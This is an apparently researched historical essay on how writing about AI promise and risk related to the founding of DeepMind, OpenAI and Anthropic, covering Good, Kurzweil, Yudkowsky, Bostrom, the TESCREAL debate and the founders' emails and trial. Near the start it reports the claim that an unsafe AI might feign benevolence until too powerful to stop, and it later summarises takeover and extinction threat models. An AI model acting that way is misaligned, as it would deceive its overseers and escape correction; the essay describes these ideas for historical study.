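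By 2010 the institute said that it existed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that a superintelligent machine pursuing almost any goal could find uses for the energy and materials that humans need. They added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was too powerful to stop, so a machine that passed every early test could still be lethal.

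Much of the earlier thinking survived in the 2010 paper. It still predicts an intelligence explosion, crediting the idea to Good and noting that Vinge and Kurzweil later gave it another name. It says AI could help to eradicate disease, avert nuclear war over the long term and make lives richer. It also still opposes bans. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky had compared suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres, and had argued that banning nanotechnology in the democracies would hand it to rogue states and terrorists. The 2010 paper rejects Joy's call for global restrictions on similar grounds, arguing that the benefits of AI and the competitive advantages it confers would make a treaty hard to enforce. Yudkowsky has since changed his mind about bans too, though much later than he did about the danger.

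The institute promoted the development of Friendly AI instead of a ban, which makes its writing hard to classify. This report counts a text as optimist writing if it tells people to build the machine carefully before someone careless does. But the research that Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed in their 2010 paper was almost all on safety: AI that keeps stable goals, models of how AI could go wrong, and ways for countries to cooperate. I. J. Good gave his readers no such list. The paper narrowly counts as risk writing, though a critic could fairly reply that "promote the development of AI with benevolent motivations" is still advice to develop AI.

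In 1999 Yudkowsky was racing against a different technology, but in 2010 he and his colleagues feared an arms race between AI developers, which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

### New prizes and inherited ones

The institute's later writing states the prize most directly in *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012). They argued that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100, and that if they do, there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one "would benefit humanity enormously if we can achieve it". They ended with recommendations for making a controlled explosion more likely.

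The third claim repeats Good's famous sentence about the last invention, including its condition that the machine be docile, and Muehlhauser and Salamon spelled out what happens if it is not. They took the size of the benefit from Good and mostly added an argument about power. They expected states and companies to see a large advantage in building AI first, since it could make a small group stronger than the traditional superpowers, and thought that this might set off an arms race. They were listing reasons why AI might come sooner, but an ambitious reader could take the same passage as a description of what there was to gain.

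Bostrom's earliest paper on the subject, "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998), is hardly a warning. In it he argued that superhuman AI could arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, comparing estimates of the brain's computing power with the growth of computer hardware, much as Kurzweil did. He thought people would certainly choose to build it, because each step toward it would bring profit, better medicines, relief from dull and dangerous work, or military advantage. He allowed that once AI reached human level, politicians might see a threat to the survival of the species and object, but he doubted that they could agree on a ban and make it work.

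In 2003 Bostrom published "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It contains the paperclip example, one of the most influential illustrations of AI risk, in which a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. In the same paper he wrote that superintelligence may be the last invention humans ever need to make, but left out Good's condition. He found it hard to think of any problem, including disease and poverty, that a superintelligence could not solve or help to solve.

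He concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. His reasoning closely resembled Yudkowsky's of 1999. Somebody will probably build superintelligence sooner or later, so humanity will have to face that risk anyway. If it arrives before nanotechnology, it can protect us from nanotechnology's dangers; otherwise we have to survive both. This conclusion puts the paper among the optimist texts, although people now remember it almost entirely as a warning.

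Bostrom's other paper of that year, "Astronomical Waste", described a larger prize than earlier writers had. He imagined a future civilisation that used the energy of the stars in our local supercluster to run human minds on computers. He estimated that there are about 10^13 such stars and that the computers around each could support 10^25 people, so each century of delay in settling the region loses the chance of about 10^38 human lives. He concluded that preventing extinction matters more than speed, because extinction would lose the whole future and delay only a small part of it. For someone who wants to maximise total happiness, he wrote, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

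These two papers are consistent. Both put survival first, and in 2003 Bostrom thought that a careful superintelligence, built early, would be the best protection. He valued speed as a means to safety, so anyone who came to believe that haste made superintelligence itself more dangerous would have to reverse his advice.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) mainly explains why a superintelligence would be hard to control and why failing to control it would likely end in doom. Bostrom compared people to children playing with a bomb. The sensible thing would be to put it down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a trigger, and one of them is bound to press it. He favoured collaboration between developers over a race, and proposed that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

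Bostrom described a larger prize in *Superintelligence* (2014) than in his earlier work, estimating that the reachable universe could hold at least 10^58 human lives. (Globaia's timeline wrongly attributes this number to his 2003 paper.) He also analysed at length what he called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology large enough for one project to take control of the world. He argued that if machine intelligence improved slowly, several projects would stay close together. If it improved within days or weeks, the leader would probably get too far ahead for the others to catch up.

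The idea that the first group to develop the technology would go on to control the universe was already circulating among transhumanists by 2000. Yudkowsky, their keenest advocate of speed, mentioned it in the *Principles* and called it mistaken. He thought a machine that powerful would no more notice the differences between people than a tidal wave notices a pond. Bostrom took the idea seriously and worked out the conditions under which it would be true, though he meant it as a hazard. This is the strongest support for Torres in these texts, because the power prize is the one that gives people a reason to race, and a risk writer gave the fullest account of it.

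### Twelve texts and four questions

The table applies the four questions from the previous section to texts from 1959 to 2014.

| Year | Text | Prize | Danger | Race | Advice to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good, IBM lecture | Utopia, no more work | Extermination | None | More research |
| 1965 | Good, ultraintelligent machine | Worth a million times Keynes | People become redundant | None | Yes, early |
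| 1993 | Vinge | "Benevolent gods" | Extinction or worse | Between rival builders | No; improve human abilities |
| 1998 | Bostrom, "How Long" | Profit, medicine, less drudgery | Brief mention | Commercial and military | None; a forecast |
| 1999 | Kurzweil, *Spiritual Machines* | Merger with machines | Dependence on machines | Competition, as a spur | Welcome it |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky, *Plan* | The Singularity, for as many as possible | Mainly from nanotechnology | Against nanotechnology | Yes, by 2010 |
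| 2000–01 | Yudkowsky, *Principles* | Endless growth for everyone | "Spare atoms" | Against nanotechnology | Yes, as fast as possible |
| 2003 | Bostrom, "Ethical Issues" | An end to disease and poverty | Paperclips | Against nanotechnology | Yes, soon and with great care |
| 2005 | Kurzweil, *Singularity Is Near* | An end to illness and ageing | No sure defence | Competition, as a spur | Welcome it |
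| 2010 | Yudkowsky and colleagues | Disease gone, richer lives | Loss of resources people need | Between rival builders | Only Friendly AI |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Enormous benefit if controlled | Loss of everything we value | Between rival builders | Only if controlled |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 10^58 lives | Doom by default | Between rival builders | Eventually, and together |

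All twelve texts describe a prize, and Good's lecture did so half a century before the institute's 2010 paper, so the risk writers cannot have been the first to present AGI as something of enormous value. They, and perhaps Good too, may not have been the first to imagine machines improving themselves. According to Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the mathematician John von Neumann considered the idea of runaway AI in the mid-1940s and rejected it. Adding early warnings such as Joy's essay or Gubrud's paper to the table would show that caution is old too, but it would not change how early the prize was described.

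The column on races changes the most. Good described no race. Around 2000, Yudkowsky and Bostrom both described a race between AI and nanotechnology, in which it made no difference which team of AI researchers finished first. In the three most recent texts, the race is between people building the same machine. The risk writers revived this kind of race, which Vinge had described in 1993, after a decade in which the leading advocates of AGI had mostly worried about something else.

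The table can't settle who drew people into building AGI, because it has no information about readers. Kurzweil's 2005 book was a bestseller and Yudkowsky's *Principles* was a page on a website, yet they have similar entries under prize and danger. The last column records what each author advised, but Torres complains that people took up the idea of the prize and ignored the advice. Readers could have done that with Good's 1959 lecture as well as with *Superintelligence*. The table also includes only texts that people still cite, many of them because of what happened to AI later. A list compiled in 1985 might have left out Good's lecture.

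### One family of ideologies

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres made the strongest case for treating all these authors together. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they had already coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics in the twenty-first century.

According to DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, Gebru and Torres argue that the framework behind much of the push for AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. The main link is Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, soon after he named transhumanism. They also argue that the movements share members, and there is plenty of evidence for this. Globaia's guide lists Bostrom under transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and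 longtermism, and Yudkowsky under Extropianism, singularitarianism and rationalism.

The part of Gebru and Torres's thesis most relevant to the idea of a great prize is their claim that people use stories of both paradise and doom to justify building the same imagined machine. In their account, paradise is the reason to want AGI, and doom is the reason to make sure that only the right people are trusted with it. Bostrom's 2003 advice and the institute's policy of promoting Friendly AI fit both parts of this description. Kurzweil fits only the part about paradise, because he had no interest in who built AGI first.

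James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, object that this is guilt by association. In their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they compare the bundle to a conspiracy theory, which relies on connections between people instead of arguments about what those people think. They also point out that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing, which the acronym obscures. They made the case again in July 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*, where they set out their own alternative futurism.

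The objection works better against the argument from eugenics than against the argument from overlap. The connections between Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the Extropians are real, and one can see them without believing in a conspiracy. But the origin of an idea doesn't necessarily explain why people acted on it. Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society explains little about a reader of Kurzweil in 2005 who expected thinking machines because of a graph of the price of computing.

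The second reply is that the bundle groups people who believe different things. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the ideologies as accepting all of them, when an effective altruist may worry about advanced AI and care nothing for transhumanism. Even Grba, who is hostile to most of this literature and places Bostrom's work on existential risk in a "techno-utopian complex", says that the field is not monolithic.

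Grba does identify a link between the warnings and the hopes in Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk. The definition covered extinction and also a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. On that definition, never building advanced technology can be a catastrophe. A writer who accepts it can want AGI delayed for a long time, but can't easily want it abandoned for good. Grba overstates the point by describing the definition almost wholly in terms of failure to progress, when ordinary extinction came first on Bostrom's list. Still, the definition helps explain why Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* about the dangers of a machine he wants people to build in the end.

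Brennan's better argument is that the shared ancestry did not lead to shared advice. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will get strange quickly, and that AI is among the most important technologies shaping it. Yet Yudkowsky concludes that people should stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen concludes that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Explaining liberal democracy to the peasant would be useful, but he would still need to know what each party wanted.

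Readers who take advice from books would do opposite things after reading Yudkowsky and Andreessen, but readers who want only information about what is possible, and decide for themselves what to do, would learn nearly the same thing from both. Torres's charge against the doomers is about the second kind of reader, and the Gebru and Torres thesis is most plausible for that kind. The thesis also blames the whole family, including Kurzweil, who reached far more people than the doomers did in these years.

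Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On what to do about AGI, Torres is now closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen, or to the position Yudkowsky himself took in *The Plan to Singularity*.

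## What laboratory founders say they read

Some of the people who read these books and essays later founded laboratories. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis started DeepMind in London in 2010, with Mustafa Suleyman. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were among the founders of OpenAI, announced in December 2015. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and set up Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021.

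Optimists such as Kurzweil may have drawn these founders to AI when they were young, and fear may have led them to start a laboratory years later. This tidy explanation would make Torres and the blogger who answered Torres each half right. Testing it means separating what interested someone in AI from what made them found a laboratory in a particular year. It also matters when they gave their reasons. Later events can't have influenced an email from 2015, though its author may have been trying to impress the recipient.

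### Legg and Kurzweil's two trends

Legg's case is the clearest link between an optimist's book and a laboratory. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Patel asked him how he had forecast AGI so early. Legg replied that he formed his beliefs around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took from it the claims that computers would keep getting exponentially more powerful for some decades and that the world's data would also grow exponentially. He reasoned that algorithms able to use more of both would become steadily more valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. Better algorithms would then make computing and data worth more, which would attract more investment. He worked out that during the 2020s it should be possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to open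 the way to AGI.

Legg also published a forecast on his blog at the end of each year, so his predictions, at least, were not shaped by hindsight. In December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that he had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. He still thought 2025 the most likely year, but his average was 2028, because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He left the forecast unchanged at the end of 2011, and in 2023 he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

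His reasons for it are less certain. In 2009 he argued from the speed of supercomputers, which he expected to reach 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, and from neuroscience, which he was then studying at University College London. He thought scientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward, and he guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex within about ten years. He did not mention growth in data, which is half of his 2023 explanation. By 2023, language models trained on huge amounts of text had made data look decisive, and people tend to remember the reasons that turned out well. A yearly update need not contain every reason, so this is only a hint that his memory had shifted. He was not a follower of Kurzweil either, and said in the same post that he had always been a bit sceptical of the claim that the growth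 rate of computing power itself rises.

Ten years before the end of 2009 is about 1999, while Legg now remembers forming his beliefs around 2001. The gap is small, but at about this time he worked for Webmind, Ben Goertzel's New York start-up, which was trying to build a thinking machine. He may have wanted to build AGI before he read Kurzweil. If so, the book gave him a date and a reason for confidence, but he already had the ambition.

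### Legg and the warnings

Legg took the danger seriously before DeepMind existed. He ended his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, by arguing that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. He wrote that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring about "an age of prosperity unlike anything seen before". The thesis won him a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's institute.

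On Halloween 2009 he spoke to about 50 people at a transhumanist meeting at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes his last slide, which set out what he expected by the early 2020s. Ordinary desktop computers would be as fast as the supercomputers of 2009, and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be working on brain-like AGI, and some would get promising results and be given time on the world's largest machines. But there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

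Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term, so by 2009 Legg was describing the danger in Yudkowsky's vocabulary. Under the December forecast, Yudkowsky's colleague Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the institute's 2010 paper, asked how Legg could be so confident and told him that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, strongly disagreed with his dates. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. This was an odd reply from someone who would soon start an AGI company, unless he thought AGI was coming whether he built it or not.

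Legg agreed with the institute about the problem but not the solution. In another post that year, about how to fund safe AGI, he wrote that the institute seemed to want a single, centrally coordinated project working towards a provably correct system. He thought that backing only one project was almost certain to fail. He proposed an organisation like a venture capital firm, which would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety, and when one team began to make serious progress, it would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

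In a 2011 interview, after DeepMind had started, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He guessed that badly built AI had a "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" chance of causing human extinction within about a year of reaching human level, and said nobody had a good estimate. When asked whether people should work out how to make AI safe before building it, he called this a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work.

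Legg is good evidence for Torres in one respect, because he knew the warnings well, believed a good part of them, and concluded that someone should pay teams to build AGI. But his forecast, his job at Webmind and his choice of thesis suggest that he was already interested in AGI for its own sake. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting people in AGI, though in the 2009 records Legg treats Yudkowsky's institute more as an opponent in an argument than as the source of his interest.

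Patel suggested to Legg that Legg's early blog posts gave speeding up safety work as the motive for DeepMind. Legg did not confirm or deny this. He said that he had been worried about safety long before DeepMind, and that in the early days it was very hard to hire anyone to work on it. His first safety researcher joined around 2013 and agreed only to a part-time role, because giving up other work might have hurt the researcher's career. Legg also said that DeepMind had "always had an AGI safety group", which seems inconsistent with a first, part-time hire three years after the company began. He may have been counting himself, or remembering the company as he would have liked it to be. He conceded, against his own interest, that DeepMind had probably accelerated AI capabilities, though he thought much of the progress would have come soon anyway.

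### Hassabis, who was never part of the crowd

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and designed computer games before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* says he has always been obsessed with intelligence and how to acquire more of it, and quotes him calling DeepMind "an ode to intelligence". UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, an introduction to an interview with his biographer Sebastian Mallaby, says he was reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds, music and mathematical logic, at Cambridge in 1994. He came away convinced that formal logic could not be the whole answer to building intelligence.

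Hofstadter neither promised a golden age nor warned of extinction, and Kurzweil had not yet written the books that influenced Legg. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's 2026 biography, quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". According to the review, Hassabis wanted to be a pure scientist who would surpass Newton and Einstein, and he identified strongly with Ender Wiggin, the boy in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* who is trained in secret to save humanity from aliens.

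Mallaby says that Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. Bostrom uses the term for a single decision-maker at the highest global level, with no effective rivals. Hassabis applied the idea to laboratories, and imagined gathering an elite group of scientists in a secluded centre to build superintelligence together, something like the Manhattan Project. Ideas about safety therefore influenced his plans for the later stages of his own project, but there is less sign that they made him want to start it.

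Hassabis now speaks more like the people he stood apart from. At Stanford in 2026 he predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). A historian who had only that talk would probably count him among Kurzweil's followers. His appearance at the 2010 Singularity Summit would be just as misleading, since 1843's *DeepMind and Google* calls his lecture there an alibi for meeting the investor Peter Thiel.

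### Musk, Altman and Bostrom's book

On 2 August 2014, within weeks of the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. This is probably the best-known endorsement any book on AI risk has had. But Musk already feared AI, and the book gave him arguments for that fear. In June 2014, before it came out, he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome, and he mentioned the *Terminator* films. According to Mallaby, he had also tried to buy DeepMind early that year, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity, and resented losing it to Google.

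The book may have had more effect on Altman. He says that he worked on AI as a student at Stanford in the mid-2000s and gave it up because nothing in the field worked. In 2016 he told the *New Yorker* that he expected hardware capable of replicating his brain in about thirteen years. That would be around 2029, the year Kurzweil predicted a machine would pass the Turing test. Altman did not mention Kurzweil, and a programmer could reach the same estimate from chip prices without having read him.

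In February 2015, three months before he proposed what became OpenAI, Altman wrote two blog posts on machine intelligence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject, and the first post contains his line about the greatest threat to humanity. In the second post he asked for government regulation, which he wrote would ideally slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys, because so much would depend on the first such machine. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute.

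Sam Altman also saw a business opportunity in AI. In June 2015 he joked at a conference that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

### The founding emails

Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the founders' emails to one another. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought it almost definitely could not. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, might begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and the staff would be paid as if they worked for a start-up. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

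A month later Altman sent a plan. The mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a first-class requirement. Musk agreed to all of it.

Altman, who went on to run the company, gives in this email the reasoning Torres attributes to people worried about AI, and he wrote it before anyone had a reason to invent it. The email combines Vinge's premise that someone else will get there first with Bostrom's account of why being first might matter. Altman accepted that the stakes were enormous and concluded that he should enter the race. But the email may not show what persuaded him. He may also have wanted to run the most important project in the world and chosen an argument that would appeal to Musk, whose fear of Google he probably knew about.

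The fear that one company would monopolize AGI persisted. In early 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that it would be very bad news if it won with its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. This was a hostile description of something like the singleton that Hassabis thought would be safest. Mallaby recounts that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and then, as Hassabis saw it, used what they had heard about his plans to double-cross him. Hassabis's attempt to keep AGI under the control of one careful group thus helped to produce a competitor, OpenAI.

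In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever used the same fear to argue against Musk's bid for control of a planned for-profit company. They wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, that he feared Hassabis might create one, and that the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator himself. In the same email they asked Altman, with whom they had worked for nearly two years, whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

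### What the trial added

The case came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On 28 April Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", and contrasted the future in *Terminator* with the one in *Star Trek*. Fortune (2026) reported that he traced the whole story of OpenAI to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for caring more about the survival of humans than of AI. According to evidence submitted before the trial, Musk and Altman had agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely and responsibly than Google and Facebook would (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which he said had all the money, computers and talent (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

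So under oath Musk credited a quarrel rather than a book. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, but a 2023 *New York Times* article places it at a party in July 2015. If Isaacson is right, the insult came before Musk tried to buy DeepMind and could have set off everything that followed. If the *Times* is right, it came two months after Altman proposed the project by email, so it can't have been the beginning. The two men may have argued more than once.

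Musk testified that he came up with the idea and the name for OpenAI, recruited the key people, including Sutskever, taught them everything he knew and provided all the initial funding, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. But Altman proposed the laboratory in the May 2015 email, and Musk agreed to talk about it. The email doesn't rule out earlier conversations, but it makes his claim that the idea was his alone look doubtful.

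OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, gave the jury a different motive, saying that Musk cared about "Elon Musk being on top" and sued because he hadn't got his way (Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026)). Savitt was arguing for his clients, but they had made the same accusation in a private email in 2017. Testifying in May, Altman denied that he had helped to steal a charity and said that OpenAI needed a for-profit structure to raise enough money (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). In a private journal from 2017, which the lawsuit also made public, Brockman wondered what would take him to a billion dollars. He wrote this two years after the founding, so it doesn't show whether he was thinking about money in 2015.

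Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers in Musk v. Altman that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, so nobody had much reason to ask the founders what they had read. She also said the case came down to whom the jurors believed. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) identified no document that settled it. The trial did confirm that the founders talked about safety and about Google from the beginning. Musk and Altman both still say, and have good legal reasons to say, that they wanted to develop AGI safely for the benefit of humanity (ABC News).

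### Brockman and Sutskever

Neither Brockman nor Sutskever came to AI through Kurzweil or Bostrom. In 2016 Brockman wrote on his blog that he had become interested after finishing school, when he read Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. Brockman was excited by the idea of a program that could understand things its author did not, but he found that nobody could yet build one, and he went on to become chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. By the time he left in 2015, neural networks had begun to work.

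Sutskever has said that he was curious about consciousness as a teenager. In about 2003, he says, learning seemed to be what computers did worst, so he sought out Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at the University of Toronto. In 2015 he left a good job at Google for OpenAI.

Writing on AI risk did reach both men, after OpenAI had started. Their announcement of the laboratory in December 2015 says it is hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society if built or used badly. A few weeks later somebody sent Musk "Should AI Be Open?", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, which argued that publishing everything would help careless or malicious builders. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. The founders took the warning seriously,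 and it led them to share less while they continued building.

In 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded a second company, Safe Superintelligence, whose stated purposes were safety and superintelligence.

### The Amodeis

Daniela Amodei remembers her brother Dario reading Kurzweil in college. This is a later recollection from someone who is also his business partner, but the detail is not obviously flattering, and Dario has since tried to distance himself from this kind of writing. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he avoided the term AGI and complained that people often discuss radical AI futures in too much of a science-fiction tone. If he were inventing intellectual influences for himself, he probably would not choose Kurzweil.

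If she is right, Dario read Kurzweil at least eight years before he worked on AI, since he finished college in 2006 and joined the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu in 2014. In between he moved from physics to biology, a change he has connected to his father's death in 2006 from an illness that doctors learned to treat a few years later. He says he then found the problems of biology too complex for human researchers and saw AI as the only technology that could close the gap. By his own account, this practical need and the first impressive results from neural networks brought him to AI. Kurzweil may have made the idea familiar, so that he recognised its importance sooner than another biologist would have.

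Dario also encountered concerns about risk early. Legg told Patel that he had known Dario since about 2005 and that they had talked about AGI safety on and off, though he did not say when those conversations began. An ambitious student could have heard about AGI's promise and its risks at around the same time, even from the same person. In 2016, while at Google, Dario was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned several general worries into technical questions that researchers could test.

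Dario has said he left OpenAI in late 2020 because he and the colleagues who left with him believed that models would keep improving as developers added computing power, but that this was not enough and someone also had to make the models safe. He has denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason, and says it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own. OpenAI's announcement at the time said only that the group would probably focus less on products and more on research. It did not mention a disagreement about safety, but a company losing its head of research would be unlikely to publicize one.

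Dario's first belief gave him a reason to build AI, and his second gave him a reason to build it separately. Neither made him fear AI enough to stop. Daniela's path is less well recorded. She studied literature and worked at Stripe before joining OpenAI in 2018, and her public statements are mostly about Anthropic.

### Whether the tidy account holds

| Founder | Did optimist writing draw them to AI? | Did fear make them start a laboratory? | Best evidence from the time |
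|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Yes, though perhaps not first | Partly | Blog and talk, 2009 |
| Hassabis | No sign of it | Not at first | Very little |
| Musk | No sign of it | Yes, of Google and of AI | Interview in 2014, emails from 2015 |
| Altman | Possibly | Yes, by his own emails | Blog and emails, 2015 |
| Brockman | No; Turing did | Hardly | Announcement, 2015 |
| Sutskever | No sign of it | Hardly in 2015 | Announcement, 2015 |
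| Dario Amodei | Yes, years before | Partly; distrust more than fear | Safety paper, 2016 |

There is little evidence that most laboratory founders got the idea of AGI as a great prize from singularity optimists. Only Legg and Dario Amodei are reported to have been influenced by Kurzweil. The others came to AI through chess, Turing, student curiosity or, in Musk's case, alarm. Several also mention science fiction, which is neither singularity optimism nor writing on AI risk, and which may have reached more of them than Kurzweil and Bostrom combined.

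Fear of a rival seems to explain the founding of OpenAI better than that of DeepMind. Musk and Altman had a rival to fear in 2015 because DeepMind already existed and Google owned it. Legg and Hassabis had no such rival in 2010. Their reasons were a forecast, a scientific ambition and, for Legg at least, a worry that nobody would have a theory of safety in time. Anthropic's founders had a different motive, distrust of OpenAI, where they worked.

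Even OpenAI's founders were largely afraid of a company, Google. Someone could dislike Google owning the most powerful technology in the world without any warning about AI, though such a warning raises the stakes. Bostrom's analysis of how one project could take control of the world turned an ordinary worry about monopoly into a worry about dictatorship. Altman and Musk clearly talked in those terms, and the word "dictatorship" appears in the email their colleagues sent them in 2017.

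Mallaby recounts that Bostrom, the best-known writer on AI risk, once asked Hinton, who taught Sutskever, why he was doing the research if he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He agreed with a version of Bostrom's warning, and his reason for continuing was neither a golden age nor a race. He did not found an AGI laboratory, and he later left Google to warn about AI.

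### How far to trust the founders

Founders have reasons to remember selectively. Someone who runs an AI company in the 2020s benefits from having foreseen AI's rise and from having worried about it early. Fear of a rival is a particularly convenient motive because it makes ambition look like a duty. Still, the emails suggest that this fear was at least partly sincere for Musk and Altman.

Documents from the time help, but they were published selectively. Musk's lawyers published the emails that supported his case, and OpenAI published others in response. Legg left a good record because he kept a blog, but he wrote in the comments under his 2009 forecast that most AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet, and did not mention AGI even in their papers for fear of being labelled cranks. If some of them had read Kurzweil or Yudkowsky, there would probably be no record of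 it.

The small number of cases is a more serious problem than anybody's honesty. Two of the seven founders in the table have a reported link to Kurzweil. If 30% of technically minded people of their generation had read him, a random group of seven would include at least two readers about 67% of the time, so finding two among the founders would be unremarkable. If only 10% had read him, it would happen about 15% of the time, and the link would look more interesting. Nobody knows the true percentage. Even a high rate of reading among founders would not show that the books led them to AI, since people who already wanted to build thinking machines were more likely to pick the books up.

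Journalists and biographers interview people who founded laboratories. They rarely look for people who read the same books, felt the same excitement or alarm, and then did nothing about it or worked on something else. There are a few examples. Kurzweil's book turned Bill Joy against the research. David Wood heard the Halloween talk by Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and thought it reckless to hope that AGI would simply take longer than Legg expected. Wood also thought it would be very hard to persuade researchers to move from AGI to Friendly AI. He ended his report by asking for someone to give a talk on Friendly AI.

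## What investors and recruits were told, and what persuaded them

Founders can forget or embellish what first motivated them, but investments have recorded dates and amounts, and sometimes a written reason. They also bear directly on Torres's charge that the doomers funded the race as well as inspiring it. But a funder may invest because a warning convinced him, or because he met the founders at an event that a writer of warnings had helped to organise. An introduction like that doesn't count towards the recruiting effect, even if the company badly needed the money.

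### DeepMind's first cheque

When Hassabis tried to raise money for a games company in London in the late 1990s, a man who called himself a venture capitalist took him to lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader. Sebastian Mallaby told the story at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. The company Hassabis was pitching in 2010 was harder to sell, because it aimed to build AGI and its first product was clearly more than a decade away.

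He went to San Francisco for the Singularity Summit. Thiel had begun funding Yudkowsky's institute in 2005, and the next year they set up the Summit at Stanford with Kurzweil, according to a biography of Altman quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*. Until 2012, both optimists and people worried about AI spoke at the Summit, to an audience of futurists, transhumanists, AI researchers and science fiction writers. Mallaby describes it as on the borderline between visionary and weirdo.

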